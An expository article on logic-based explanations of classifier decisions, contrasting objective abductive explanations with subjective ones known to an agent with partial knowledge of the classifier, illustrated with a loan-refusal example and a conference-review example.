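# Objective and subjective explanations: when an agent must know why a classifier decided as it did

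## Classifiers, sufficient conditions and partial knowledge

A classifier is a function that assigns one decision to every possible input. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications, and hospitals use them to read test results. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to explain why a classifier made a particular decision. Logicians in the field have mostly worked with classifiers they know completely, but the people affected by a decision seldom have such knowledge. For this reason, *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini 2022) distinguishes objective explanations, which hold of the actual classifier whether or not anyone knows them, from subjective ones, which an agent with partial knowledge knows to hold. A classifier small enough to print in full can show why this distinction matters.

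Lorini's *Non-Classical Logics for Explanations in AI Systems* (2022), the slides of a seminar talk at Imperial College London, gives the example of Bob, whose loan application a bank has refused. The bank considers three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a permanent job, a good salary (more than €3,000 a month), and EU citizenship. Bob has only the good salary. Under its actual rule, f1, the bank accepts anyone who has a permanent job or has both a good salary and EU citizenship.

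| Permanent job | Good salary | EU citizen | Decision under f1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse (Bob) |
| no | yes | yes | accept |
| yes | no | no | accept |
| yes | no | yes | accept |
| yes | yes | no | accept |
| yes | yes | yes | accept |

Here we treat the table as the classifier. The bank might use a decision tree, a neural network or a clerk with a checklist, but if they all give the same last column, they are the same function. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) relied on this in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* when they converted classifiers that calculate probabilities into equivalent yes/no diagrams.

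Each row is an instance, a complete input with a value for every feature. Three yes/no features make eight instances. Salary is a number, but the table records only which side of €3,000 it falls on, which keeps the table finite. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, does the same with a decision tree that takes a patient's age and body mass index. The tree only compares these numbers with a few thresholds, so twelve combinations of three age bands and four weight bands can represent infinitely many patients.

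### Sufficient conditions and abductive explanations

A term is a list of feature values, and it may leave features out. The term "No permanent job and not an EU citizen" leaves out salary, so it covers the first and third rows of the table.

A term is a sufficient condition for a decision if it guarantees that decision whatever the other features are, which means that every row it covers in the table has that decision in the last column. Logicians call such a term an implicant. Sufficient conditions are easy to find. Bob's complete description (no permanent job, good salary, not an EU citizen) is a sufficient condition for his refusal because it covers only his row. Adding parts to a term never enlarges the set of rows it covers, so a sufficient condition stays sufficient however much irrelevant detail it includes.

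An abductive explanation is a sufficient condition that is true of the instance and stops being sufficient if any part is dropped. "No permanent job and not an EU citizen" is an abductive explanation in Bob's case. It is true of Bob, and it is sufficient because the bank refuses both applicants it covers. Neither part is sufficient alone. "No permanent job" also covers the applicant with a good salary and EU citizenship, whom the bank accepts. "Not an EU citizen" also covers people with permanent jobs, all of whom the bank accepts.

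Bob has no second abductive explanation either. Any term that is true of him but omits his lack of a permanent job also covers someone with his salary and citizenship who has a permanent job, and that person gets the loan. If the term omits his citizenship instead, it also covers an EU citizen with his salary and job situation, who gets the loan too. Every sufficient condition for Bob's refusal must therefore include both his citizenship and his lack of a permanent job, and adding his salary, the only other feature, would be redundant.

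The term must also be true of the instance. "No permanent job and no good salary" also guarantees refusal under f1, and neither part can be dropped. But it does not explain Bob's refusal, because Bob has a good salary, though it does explain the refusal of an EU citizen who has neither the job nor the salary. An applicant with none of the three features has both explanations.

Accepted applicants can have several abductive explanations as well. Someone with a permanent job, a good salary and EU citizenship gets the loan, and "permanent job" explains it, but so does "good salary and EU citizen". The second is longer, but it is still an abductive explanation because neither of its parts can be removed. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, allow the statement that a classifier decided "because" of a term only if the decision has no other abductive explanation. Bob's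 refusal meets this condition, so we can say that the bank refused him because he has no permanent job and is not an EU citizen.

These explanations rest on invariance. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, connect it with the view in the philosophy of science that a causal explanation must stay stable under hypothetical changes. If Bob's job situation and citizenship stay fixed, he is refused whatever his salary. They add that a classifier is a very simple causal system, with only inputs and one output, so most of the philosophers' disputes about causal chains do not arise for it.

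### Where the notion came from

"Prime implicant" is an older name for a sufficient condition that stops being sufficient if any part is removed. The concept has been basic to the theory of yes/no functions since the philosopher W. V. Quine's work in the 1950s, beginning with *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions* (1952). Researchers in artificial intelligence first used prime implicants for other purposes, such as diagnosing faulty devices, as Darwiche and Hirth recount. They began applying them to classifiers only recently.

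Shih and colleagues introduced it in 2018 under the name "PI-explanation" (PI stands for prime implicant). Their small example is a university that considers work experience, whether the applicant is applying for the first time, the entrance exam and school grades. It rejects a first-time applicant who has work experience but did badly on both the exam and the grades, and the only explanation is the exam together with the grades. Their larger example is a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from sixteen votes. Its decision about one Republican, whom it labelled correctly, had thirty explanations, the shortest containing nine votes, whereas Bob's has one explanation with two parts.

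The word "abductive" came from Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Abduction is reasoning from something observed back to hypotheses that would account for it. Here the observation is the decision, the classifier is the background theory, and the hypotheses are the feature values of the instance. They also gave a procedure that works for any model that a constraint solver can handle (a program that checks whether a set of conditions can hold together), and tried it on neural networks:

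1. Start with the complete instance.
2. Delete one feature value and ask the solver whether the remaining values still force the decision.
3. If they do, leave the value out for good. If they do not, put it back.
4. Go on until every value has had its turn.

For Bob, the procedure removes the salary and keeps the other two values, whatever the order. For the applicant who has everything, the explanation depends on the order. If the procedure tries removing the permanent job first, it ends with "good salary and EU citizen"; if it tries removing the salary first, it ends with "permanent job". The procedure queries the solver once per feature. Finding the shortest explanation is much harder, and in the worst case the number of queries grows exponentially.

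Abductive explanations are also commonly called "sufficient reasons", the name Darwiche and Hirth preferred. Such an explanation need not be one a person would think of. Darwiche shows an image that a neural network correctly classified as a zero rather than a one. Three white pixels out of 256 form an abductive explanation of that decision. The network will classify any image with those three pixels white as a zero, whatever the other 253 look like, even though three white pixels hardly make an image a zero.

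A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision. Bob has two, since either a permanent job or EU citizenship alone would have got him the loan. As *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) illustrates, each abductive explanation is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa.

### Knowing a rule only in part

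So far we have assumed that someone can see the last column of the table, but Bob cannot. We can describe what he knows using the standard definition from logic, under which an agent knows something if it is true in every possibility the agent cannot rule out.

Liu and Lorini first applied this definition to uncertainty about the applicant. In their example, an online system uses a deliberately biased rule that accepts loan applicants who are employed and are either male or own property. A woman who owns an apartment applies but forgets to fill in whether she has a job. The system, which they treat as the agent, knows the whole rule but not whether she is employed, so it does not know whether the right decision is to accept or refuse her. It does know that if she is employed, the decision is to accept, because that conditional is true in both possibilities.

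Bob, by contrast, knows everything about the applicant, who is himself, but is unsure about the bank's rule. The possibilities he must consider are therefore whole classifiers. An agent's admissible classifiers are all those compatible with what the agent knows, and the agent knows something about the bank's rule if it is true of every admissible classifier.

In Lorini's example, Bob knows that the bank refused him, that it accepts everyone who has a permanent job, and that it refuses everyone who has neither a permanent job nor a good salary. Eight rows with two possible entries each make 2⁸ = 256 conceivable rules. The fact about permanent jobs settles four rows and leaves 16 rules. The fact about people with neither a permanent job nor a good salary settles two more rows and leaves 4 rules. Bob's own refusal settles his row and leaves 2. These two rules differ only on applicants with a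 good salary and EU citizenship but no permanent job, whom f1 accepts and the other rule refuses.

This gives exact meanings to "white box" and "black box". A classifier is a white box for an agent if only one classifier is admissible, and a black box if several are. Liu and Lorini use "black box" to describe the agent's knowledge, whereas in everyday use it describes a machine whose workings nobody can follow. The same loan rule is a white box for the bank and a black box for Bob. Both of the rules Bob has in mind are transparent, but he cannot tell which one the bank uses. The definition also allows for degrees, because someone with four admissible rules knows less than someone with two. Liu and Lorini point out that ordinary propositional logic cannot represent such partial knowledge, since a formula either captures the classifier's function completely or fails to capture it. Yet it is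 fairly common in practice. For example, people may learn from the training data or the training process that a certain feature can only help an applicant, without learning anything else.

Bob knows that a permanent job would have changed the outcome, because he would have got the loan with one under both rules. He does not know whether EU citizenship would have changed it.

Under this definition of knowledge, the actual rule is always among the admissible ones, so an agent can never know something false about it. The definition therefore doesn't cover a misinformed Bob who has wrongly ruled out f1. The agent is also an ideal reasoner, who knows everything that follows from what he knows. Real applicants don't reason this well, but the idealisation means that any gap in Bob's knowledge is due to missing information rather than a failure to think hard enough.

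Bob cannot verify the explanation of his own refusal. Citizenship is a necessary part of that explanation because the bank accepts an EU citizen with a good salary and no permanent job, and Bob does not know how the bank decides that one case. Since the bank uses rule f1, the abductive explanation of its decision is "no permanent job and not an EU citizen". Bob could guess this and be right, but does he have an explanation if he cannot tell that it is true?

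## Objective and subjective explanations defined

Under Liu and Lorini's definitions, Bob could name the objective explanation of his refusal by a lucky guess, but he would still have no subjective explanation, because he would not know that he had guessed right. Liu and Lorini state both definitions in a modal logic, which has operators for what holds necessarily and what holds possibly. Sentences in this logic describe a table whose rows are instances and whose columns are rules.

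### A column for every admissible rule

Such a table is formally called a multi-classifier model. It consists of a set S of instances and a set Φ of classifiers, each of which assigns a decision to every instance in S. Φ contains exactly the agent's admissible classifiers. In Bob's case, S contains the eight possible applicants, and Φ contains f1 and the only other rule he cannot exclude, f2, which accepts people with a permanent job and nobody else.

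| Applicant | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three features | refuse | refuse |
| EU citizen only | refuse | refuse |
| good salary only (Bob) | refuse | refuse |
| good salary, EU citizen | accept | refuse |
| permanent job only | accept | accept |
| permanent job, EU citizen | accept | accept |
| permanent job, good salary | accept | accept |
| all three features | accept | accept |

A pair (s, f), where s is the actual instance and f is the actual rule, marks one cell of the table. For Bob, this is the cell in row "good salary only" and column f1. He knows the row but not the column.

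Every sentence of the logic is true or false at a cell. The simplest sentences name a feature or a decision. For example, "job" is true at a cell if the applicant in that row has a permanent job, and t(accept) is true if the cell contains "accept". Longer sentences use ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and → for "if … then".

The formula □Iφ is true at a cell if φ is true at every cell in the same column, so □I means "for every instance, under this rule". The formula □Fφ is true at a cell if φ is true at every cell in the same row, so □F means "for this instance, under every admissible rule".

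At Bob's cell, the formula □I(job → t(accept)) is true because f1 accepts all four applicants with a permanent job. The formula □I(¬job → t(refuse)) is false there because f1 accepts the applicant who has a good salary and EU citizenship but no permanent job. This second formula is true one column to the right because f2 refuses everyone without a permanent job.

□F t(refuse) is also true at Bob's cell, because both rules refuse him. □F t(accept) is false in the next row down, still under f1. The bank accepts this applicant, so t(accept) is true there, but f2 would refuse her.

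□F expresses knowledge, because an agent knows whatever holds under all the rules she cannot exclude. In *Logics for Binary-input Classifiers and Their Explanations*, Liu and Lorini (2022) read □F t(c) as "the agent knows that the decision is c". The two operators together express knowledge of general facts. For example, □F□I(job → t(accept)) means that Bob knows the bank accepts everyone with a permanent job.

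### Putting "the agent knows" in front of an explanation

Minimality needs one more piece of notation. If X is a set of features, ⟨X⟩φ is true at a cell if φ is true somewhere in the same column at an instance with the same values for the features in X. The features outside X may take any values. Write λ for a term, x for a decision and Atm(λ) for the set of features that λ mentions. Liu and Lorini's definition of a prime implicant is then:

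PImp(λ, x) = □I( λ → ( t(x) ∧ ⋀ ⟨Atm(λ) ∖ {p}⟩ ¬t(x) ) ), where the large ⋀ joins one condition for each feature p in Atm(λ).

In words, every instance that fits λ gets decision x, but if we drop any one feature from λ, some instance that fits the rest gets a different decision.

Under f1, "no permanent job and not an EU citizen" is a prime implicant for refusal because f1 refuses both applicants who fit this description, and dropping either part would make it also fit someone f1 accepts.

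*On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (Béjar, Morgado and colleagues, 2023) points out that testing one feature at a time is enough. A sufficient condition stays sufficient when we add to it, so if removing one part makes a term insufficient, removing more cannot make it sufficient again. The shortest explanation for the Republican in the voting example had nine parts. It contains 511 smaller terms, counting the empty one, but we need to check only the nine that leave out one part.

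These checks must all succeed, so a conjunction joins them. The corresponding formula in *Logics for Binary-input Classifiers* has a disjunction, which would require only one part of the term to be indispensable. Bob's complete description would then count as an explanation of his refusal, because his lack of a permanent job is indispensable, even though his salary is redundant. The disjunction is evidently a misprint, since Liu and Lorini write beside the formula that no smaller part of the term may be sufficient.

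An abductive explanation is a prime implicant that is true of the actual instance:

AXp(λ, x) = λ ∧ PImp(λ, x)

The subjective versions put □F in front:

SubPImp(λ, x) = □F PImp(λ, x)

SubAXp(λ, x) = □F AXp(λ, x)

Liu and Lorini call PImp global, because it describes a rule and has the same truth value in every row of a column. AXp is local, because it also depends on the row. The four notions form a two-by-two table, here with examples from Bob's case:

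| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | AXp: "no permanent job and not an EU citizen" explains Bob's refusal | PImp: "good salary and EU citizen" is a prime implicant for acceptance |
| Subjective | SubAXp: Bob knows that "permanent job" explains the acceptance of any applicant who has one | SubPImp: Bob knows that "permanent job" is a prime implicant for acceptance |

Bob can thus explain the acceptance of a neighbour with a permanent job, although he cannot explain his own refusal.

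The local and global notions are easy to confuse. In another example, Liu and Lorini describe an author who has submitted a paper to a conference that selects papers automatically by their significance, originality, clarity and anonymity. She knows that the system accepts papers with all four qualities, rejects every paper that is not anonymous, and never rejects a paper for gaining a quality when it would have accepted it without that quality. "Not anonymous" is therefore a prime implicant for rejection under every rule she considers possible, so she knows that it is one. But her own paper is anonymous, so the term does not explain the decision on it. Liu and Lorini print SubAXp for what she knows here, but only SubPImp is true.

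### What follows from the definitions

Once we have fixed Φ, whether a term is a subjective explanation is a matter of fact, not opinion, because it depends only on whether the term is an abductive explanation in every column. One of these columns is the actual rule, so every subjective explanation is also an objective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives the general principle that agents know only truths, written Kφ → φ.

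Two people with different information can therefore know different correct explanations of the same decision. One person may know that "permanent job" explains why the applicant with all three features was accepted, while another, who doesn't know how the bank treats permanent jobs, knows that "good salary and EU citizen" explains it.

If only one rule is admissible, each row has a single cell, and putting □F in front of a formula doesn't change whether it is true. Objective and subjective explanations then coincide, so logicians who assumed complete knowledge of the classifier had no need to distinguish them. An agent can sometimes know why a classifier made a decision without complete knowledge of it. Bob has two admissible rules and still knows why the bank accepts people with permanent jobs, because "permanent job" is an abductive explanation under both.

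This last condition is demanding, since the same term has to work in every column. Compare two claims:

- There is a term that Bob knows to be an abductive explanation.
- Bob knows that there is a term that is an abductive explanation.

A subjective explanation requires a particular term that Bob knows to be the explanation. This is stronger than requiring him to know only that some term explains the decision, since that would allow the term to change from one column to the next.

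Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, draw a parallel distinction between ways of knowing what would have changed an outcome. In their example, an applicant gets a job offer if her field and gender match what the recruiter wants in that round. A woman applies in IT when the recruiter wants a woman in sales, and she gets no offer. If she can see the recruiter's preference afterwards, she knows that applying in sales would have got her the offer. Otherwise, as far as she knows, the recruiter may have wanted an accountant, and she knows only that some other application would have succeeded. They prove that requiring a system to always give applicants the specific knowledge is strictly stronger than requiring it to give them only the general kind.

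Moving along a row changes the rule but not the applicant, so a term that is true of Bob in one column is true of him in all of them. SubAXp(λ, x) is therefore equivalent to λ ∧ SubPImp(λ, x). Bob can check λ against his own application, but he lacks the general knowledge of the rule that the second conjunct requires, including how the rule treats people who differ from him. So although an explanation of one person's refusal is local in Liu and Lorini's sense, nobody can know it from that person's case alone.

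### Proofs and computation

Liu and Lorini gave axioms for this logic and proved them sound and complete, meaning that a sentence is derivable from them exactly when it is true at every cell of every multi-classifier model. Both operators obey the laws of the modal logic S5, and □F□I is equivalent to □I□F because both cover the whole table. Further axioms state that each cell has exactly one decision and that the features stay constant along a row. If there are finitely many features, one more axiom states that a rule never gives two decisions for the same complete description. With infinitely many features, no finite sentence can describe a complete instance, so Liu and Lorini dropped this axiom and proved that the remaining ones are still complete.

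They also studied how hard it is to decide whether a sentence is satisfiable, meaning true at some cell of some model. With a fixed, finite set of features, this takes polynomial time in the length of the sentence. The proof relies on the number of models being finite and not growing with the sentence. The result is less practical than it sounds, because three yes/no features already allow 256 rules and 2²⁵⁶ sets of rules, a 78-digit number.

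Liu and Lorini show that if the supply of features is infinite, the problem is in NEXPTIME, the class of problems that a machine can solve in exponential time if it is allowed to guess. This is only an upper bound, and Lorini listed the exact complexity as an open problem in November 2022. *A Unified Logical Framework* contains a sharper result, NEXPTIME-completeness, but for a logic with a single, known rule and different basic operators.

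Testing a proposed explanation is much easier when the table is already written out. The test takes time polynomial in the table's size, and Bob's sixteen cells can be checked by hand. But with n yes/no features the table has 2ⁿ rows, and an agent who knows nothing about a yes/no classifier needs a column for each of 2 to the power 2ⁿ rules. Practical methods therefore have to work from a short description of what the agent knows. Liu and Lorini ask whether, given a finite list of facts about the classifier, there is a term that is an abductive explanation under every rule that fits them.

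### Ignorance of the input

Unlike Bob, who knows his row but is unsure of the column, an agent can know the column and be unsure of the row. The online loan system was in this position when a woman forgot to fill in whether she had a job. Liu and Lorini represent such cases by adding a set Obs, which contains the features the agent can observe, to a model with one known rule. The agent cannot tell two instances apart if they agree on every feature in Obs. The knowledge operator K ranges over all the instances that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. These instances form part of a column, whereas □F ranges over a row.

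The loan system also has partial knowledge of explanations, because it knows that if the woman is employed, "employed and owns property" is an abductive explanation of her acceptance.

Not knowing the full input is less of an obstacle to finding an explanation than not knowing the rule. An agent who knows the rule and can observe enough features to determine the decision can run the deletion procedure of Ignatiev and colleagues on those features. She knows that the result is an abductive explanation because she checked every step against the rule. Bob can observe every feature and knows the decision, but he cannot use this procedure because he does not know whether the rule is f1 or f2, and only one of them allows him to delete the citizenship feature.

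Béjar and colleagues also cover cases in which the missing features leave several decisions open. Their example is a decision tree that sorts patients into four classes, from probable dengue fever to probable absence of it, by six measurements such as temperature and platelet count. One patient's temperature and count of neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) are missing. The other four measurements rule out the two classes without dengue, but don't determine whether dengue is "likely" or "probable". A doctor can still get an abductive explanation of why the result must be one of the two dengue classes. Béjar and colleagues prove that, for any given family of classifiers, computing one such explanation with missing inputs is in the same complexity class as computing one with complete inputs.

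### Idealisations

Liu and Lorini call their logic "intrinsically single-agent". It can represent what Bob knows about the bank's rule, but not what he knows about a loan officer's knowledge or how he could come to share it. They leave the extension to several agents for future work. Finkbeiner and Siber's logic gives each agent a separate knowledge operator and also covers events over time.

The agent is an ideal reasoner, so she counts as knowing any explanation that all her admissible rules share, even if a computer would need years to find it. The S5 laws apply to □F, so she also knows what she knows and what she does not know. For example, if Bob has no subjective explanation, he knows that he has none.

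The restriction to yes/no features is the easiest to remove. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) defines abductive explanations in the same way for features with any range of values. Liu and Lorini's logic already allows any finite number of possible decisions.

A user of the model must also choose which instances S contains. Liu and Lorini allow S to omit impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man, and this choice can change the explanations. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that makes a positive decision if at least one of two features is present. The explanation of a negative decision is normally that both are absent. But if the first feature never occurs without the second, the absence of the second is sufficient alone, so the explanation becomes shorter even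 though the classifier has not changed.

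## Why every decision has an explanation but not always a known one

Every decision of a classifier with finitely many features has an abductive explanation, so Bob can know that his refusal has one without knowing which rule the bank uses. The proof is short enough for him to follow, but he cannot learn from it what his explanation is.

### Why an explanation always exists

We can find an explanation for any decision by starting with the instance's complete description. This term covers only one row of the table, and a classifier gives only one decision in each row, so the term is a sufficient condition for that decision. We then drop parts one at a time, as long as what remains is still sufficient, until we can drop no more. With n features, this takes at most n deletions. The final term is true of the instance because all its parts come from the instance's description. It guarantees the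 decision because every deletion left a sufficient condition, and it is minimal because dropping any remaining part would not.

The deletion procedure of Ignatiev and colleagues carries out this proof on a computer. The proof shows only that an explanation exists, and finding one can still take a long time. Each step must check whether a shorter term is sufficient, and *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* notes that this check is co-NP-complete. A single applicant who fits the term but gets a different decision shows that the term is not sufficient, but every known method for confirming that a term is sufficient takes exponentially growing time in the worst case.

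If a bank refuses everybody, nothing about Bob made a difference to his refusal, so we can drop all three parts of his description. This leaves the empty term as the explanation. Liu and Lorini count the empty term as a term by convention. Without this convention, the decisions of a classifier that treats everyone alike would have no explanation.

### The finiteness condition

Liu and Lorini state the result for a slightly wider class of classifiers. A classifier is definite for a set X of features if any two instances that agree on X get the same decision. The loan rule f1 is definite for all three features together, while f2, which looks only at permanent jobs, is definite for that one feature. If a classifier is definite for some finite X, we can start the deletions from the part of the description that concerns X, since this part is already sufficient. In Liu and Lorini's notation, the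 following formula is therefore true of every instance under every classifier:

(t(x) ∧ Def(X)) → ⋁ AXp(λ, x)

Here Def(X) means that the classifier is definite for the finite set X, and the large ⋁ joins one alternative for each term λ that mentions only features in X. The formula also means that we only have to search these terms to find an explanation. For example, every decision under f2 has an explanation that mentions at most the applicant's job.

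If there are finitely many features, every classifier is definite for the set of all features. If there are infinitely many features but finitely many instances, every classifier is still definite for some finite set of features. For each pair of instances, we can pick a feature on which they differ, and these finitely many features distinguish all the instances. Liu and Lorini could therefore also state the condition simply as S being finite.

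With infinitely many features and infinitely many instances, the result can fail. A counterexample in *A Unified Logical Framework* covers, for example, a classifier that accepts an applicant only if she meets every requirement on an infinite list. A term has finitely many parts, so any term that is true of an accepted applicant leaves out some requirement. That term is also true of an applicant who fails only that requirement, whom the classifier refuses. No term is therefore sufficient for acceptance, so the acceptance has no abductive explanation. Refusals do have explanations, since failing any one requirement is enough for refusal.

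Allowing infinitely long terms would not always rescue the principle. It would work in the previous example, because the successful applicant's complete description would be a sufficient condition and every part of it would be indispensable. But it would fail for a classifier that accepts anyone who meets infinitely many of the requirements. If an applicant meets them all, any infinite selection of them is sufficient for her acceptance and remains sufficient after we drop one. We could therefore keep deleting requirements without ever reaching a minimal term. The proof needs finiteness both to provide a sufficient term to start from and to make the deletions stop.

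### Why Bob does not know his explanation

Bob's bank uses only three features, so his refusal has an abductive explanation under each of the two rules he considers possible. A subjective explanation would have to be a single term that explains the refusal under both. Only eight terms are true of Bob, counting the empty one, so we can check them all.

| Term | Under f1 | Under f2 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty term) | not sufficient | not sufficient |
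| good salary | not sufficient | not sufficient |
| not an EU citizen | not sufficient | not sufficient |
| good salary, not an EU citizen | not sufficient | not sufficient |
| no permanent job | not sufficient | abductive explanation |
| no permanent job, good salary | not sufficient | sufficient, but salary is redundant |
| no permanent job, not an EU citizen | abductive explanation | sufficient, but citizenship is redundant |
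| complete description | sufficient, but salary is redundant | sufficient, but salary and citizenship are redundant |

No row has an abductive explanation in both columns. Bob knows the decision, but no term is a subjective explanation of it, which Lorini lists as a "negative property" of black boxes. Two admissible rules, the fewest a black box can have, are enough to produce this result.

An abductive explanation appears in only two rows, so Bob knows that the bank refused him either because he has no permanent job or because he has no permanent job and is not an EU citizen. He does not know whether citizenship is part of the explanation.

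Liu and Lorini say that "the minimality condition can collapse" when we move from objective to subjective explanation. Sufficiency is easier to preserve, because we can always lengthen a term until it is sufficient under every admissible rule. But each part we add for one rule may be redundant under another.

Knowing that a term is minimal also requires a different kind of information from knowing that it is sufficient. To know that "no permanent job and not an EU citizen" is sufficient, Bob must know that the bank refuses everyone who fits this description. To know that the citizenship part cannot be dropped, he must know that the bank would accept somebody who has no permanent job. He knows only that the bank refuses three of the four kinds of people without permanent jobs, so he cannot tell whether it would accept the fourth.

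### Knowing that there is an explanation and knowing which it is

We can now write down the two claims about Bob that the definition of a subjective explanation keeps apart. The large ⋁ in each ranges over the terms λ:

- □F ⋁ AXp(λ, refuse): Bob knows that some term explains his refusal.
- ⋁ □F AXp(λ, refuse): there is some term that Bob knows to explain his refusal.

The two formulas differ only in the order of their operators, but the one that begins with □F is true of Bob and the other is false. Knowledge distributes over "and", since someone who knows that A and B are both true knows each of them. It does not distribute over "or", since a person can know that a coin landed either heads or tails without knowing which.

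Philosophers have long studied this difference through questions. *A Logic of Knowing Why* (Xu, Wang and Studer, 2016) begins with an example from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, "Who murdered Mary?" Someone who asks this already knows that someone murdered Mary, in symbols K∃x M(x, Mary). She wants there to be a particular person whom she knows to have murdered Mary, ∃x K M(x, Mary). Philosophers call the general kind of knowledge *de dicto* and knowledge about a particular person or thing *de re*.

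Hintikka thought that why-questions were an exception. Someone who asks why φ is true already knows φ, and in his analysis knowing φ was also all she was asking for. Xu and colleagues disagree, and quantify over explanations as we do over suspects. Someone who asks why φ is true then knows that φ has an explanation, K∃x E(x, φ), and wants to know of a particular explanation that it explains φ, ∃x K E(x, φ). This lets them say that a person may know that Fermat's last theorem is true without knowing why. A subjective explanation fits the same pattern, with terms as the possible explanations.

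For a classifier with finitely many features, however, knowing that there is an explanation amounts to no more than knowing the decision. Suppose that Bob knows the bank refused him, which means that every admissible rule refuses him. Choose any one of these rules. If we run the deletions under this rule, starting from Bob's complete description, we get a term that explains his refusal under it. We could have chosen any admissible rule, so each column of the table contains an explanation, and Bob knows that there is one. The converse is immediate, because a term can explain a refusal only if there was a refusal. In symbols:

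□F t(x) ↔ □F ⋁ AXp(λ, x)

Hintikka was therefore half right about classifiers. To ask why the bank refused him, Bob only needs to know that it did, but he wants to find out something more. The equivalence fails in Xu and colleagues' own logic, where a statement can be true in some possible situation without having any explanation there.

The proof also shows why we cannot swap the operators. We run the deletions separately for each rule, so they may end with different terms.

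It would not even help if every two admissible rules had an explanation in common. Suppose that an applicant with all three features knows that the bank accepted her. She also knows that it uses one of these rules:

- Accept anyone with a permanent job or a good salary.
- Accept anyone with a good salary or EU citizenship.
- Accept anyone with a permanent job or EU citizenship.

Any two of these rules share an explanation of her acceptance, but no term explains it under all three. "Good salary", for instance, explains it only under the two rules that mention salary. "Permanent job and good salary" is sufficient whichever rule the bank uses, because each rule accepts people for at least one of these two features. She also knows that one part of this term is redundant, since a single feature is enough under each rule. But she can't safely remove either part, because the salary is needed under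 one rule and the job under another.

### Three ways to lack a subjective explanation

An agent can lack a subjective explanation because she does not know the decision. A subjective explanation must guarantee the same decision under every admissible rule, so if the rules classify the instance differently, no term qualifies.

Even if the agent knows the decision, she may not know that a given term is sufficient for it, as with "no permanent job" in Bob's case. Or she may know that a term is sufficient but not that it is minimal, as Bob does with "no permanent job and not an EU citizen".

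An agent who knows the decision always knows at least one sufficient condition, because she knows that the complete description is sufficient under every admissible rule. If she has no subjective explanation, it is because she cannot establish that any known sufficient condition is minimal.

We can see how these failures are distributed by asking which of the eight possible applicants Bob could explain the bank's decision to:

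| Applicant | Does Bob know the decision? | Does he have a subjective explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| any of the four with a permanent job | yes, accept | yes, "permanent job" |
| good salary, EU citizen | no | no |
| good salary only (Bob) | yes, refuse | no |
| EU citizen only | yes, refuse | no |
| none of the three features | yes, refuse | no |

Bob has no subjective explanation for the refusals in the last two rows, even though he can derive them from a rule he knows, which many people would call an explanation. The rule is that the bank refuses everyone who has neither a permanent job nor a good salary. Under f2, however, the salary is irrelevant, since the bank would refuse these applicants for lack of a permanent job alone. Knowing a correct rule that covers a case is therefore not enough for a subjective explanation, because part of the rule's condition may be unnecessary.

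### The conference paper again

Liu and Lorini introduced the failure of the principle with a different example, in which an author knows only three general facts about how an automated conference selects papers. Her paper is significant, original and anonymous, but not clear.

Liu and Lorini show that she has no subjective explanation of her acceptance by comparing two of the rules she considers possible. The first accepts anonymous papers that are original or clear, so "original and anonymous" explains the acceptance. The second accepts anonymous papers that are significant, so the explanation is "significant and anonymous". Neither term is sufficient for acceptance under both rules. The combined term "significant, original and anonymous" is sufficient under both, but "significant" is redundant under the first rule and "original" is redundant under the second.

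This argument is correct, but the author's position is worse than it suggests, because 19 rules are admissible. The system rejects all papers that are not anonymous, so the rules can differ only on the eight kinds of anonymous paper, which vary in significance, originality and clarity. Gaining a quality also never turns an acceptance into a rejection, and 20 yes/no functions of three features meet this condition. The author can exclude the one that always gives a no, because the system accepts papers with all four qualities.

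Some of these rules reject her paper, which lacks only clarity. Such a rule must also reject every other unclear paper, since none of them has a quality that hers lacks. It can accept only papers that are both clear and anonymous, depending on their significance and originality. Six rules fit this description without penalising a paper for having a quality, and the author can exclude the one that rejects everything. So 5 of the 19 rules reject her paper and 14 accept it. The strictest of the five accepts only papers with all four qualities.

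The author therefore does not even know that the system accepted her paper, so she lacks a subjective explanation of the decision. Bob's case, which Lorini used in his talk, is a cleaner counterexample because Bob knows the decision and lacks only the explanation.

Suppose that the author now hears that her paper is in. The five rules that reject it drop out, and the other fourteen explain the acceptance as follows:

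| What explains the acceptance | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| "anonymous" | 1 |
| "significant and anonymous" only | 3 |
| "original and anonymous" only | 3 |
| "significant and anonymous", and also "original and anonymous" | 2 |
| "significant, original and anonymous" | 5 |

She still has no subjective explanation, now for the same reason as Bob. No term explains the acceptance under more than 5 of the 14 rules. "Significant, original and anonymous" is sufficient under all 14, but under 9 of them part of it is redundant.

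The lack of clarity does not appear in the table. The system never penalises a paper for being clearer, so being unclear cannot have helped. The author can therefore rule it out as part of any explanation without knowing anything more about the rule.

### Spinoza and Leibniz

Liu and Lorini call the guarantee that every decision has an abductive explanation the "principle of sufficient reason", after a much older claim in metaphysics. They cite the second proof of God's existence in Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677), which begins, "Of everything whatsoever a cause or reason must be assigned". Spinoza requires a reason for a thing's non-existence as well as its existence. For example, there are no square circles because their nature involves a contradiction. The classifier version similarly covers refusals as well as acceptances.

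Spinoza's principle is about what reasons there are, and does not require anyone to have found them. But the *Ethics* also contains an axiom that knowledge of an effect depends on knowledge of its cause. If the axiom is about knowing facts, Bob is a counterexample, because he knows that the bank refused him without knowing the explanation. However, Spinoza's Latin word *cognitio* can also mean understanding, and it is much more plausible that Bob does not understand his refusal.

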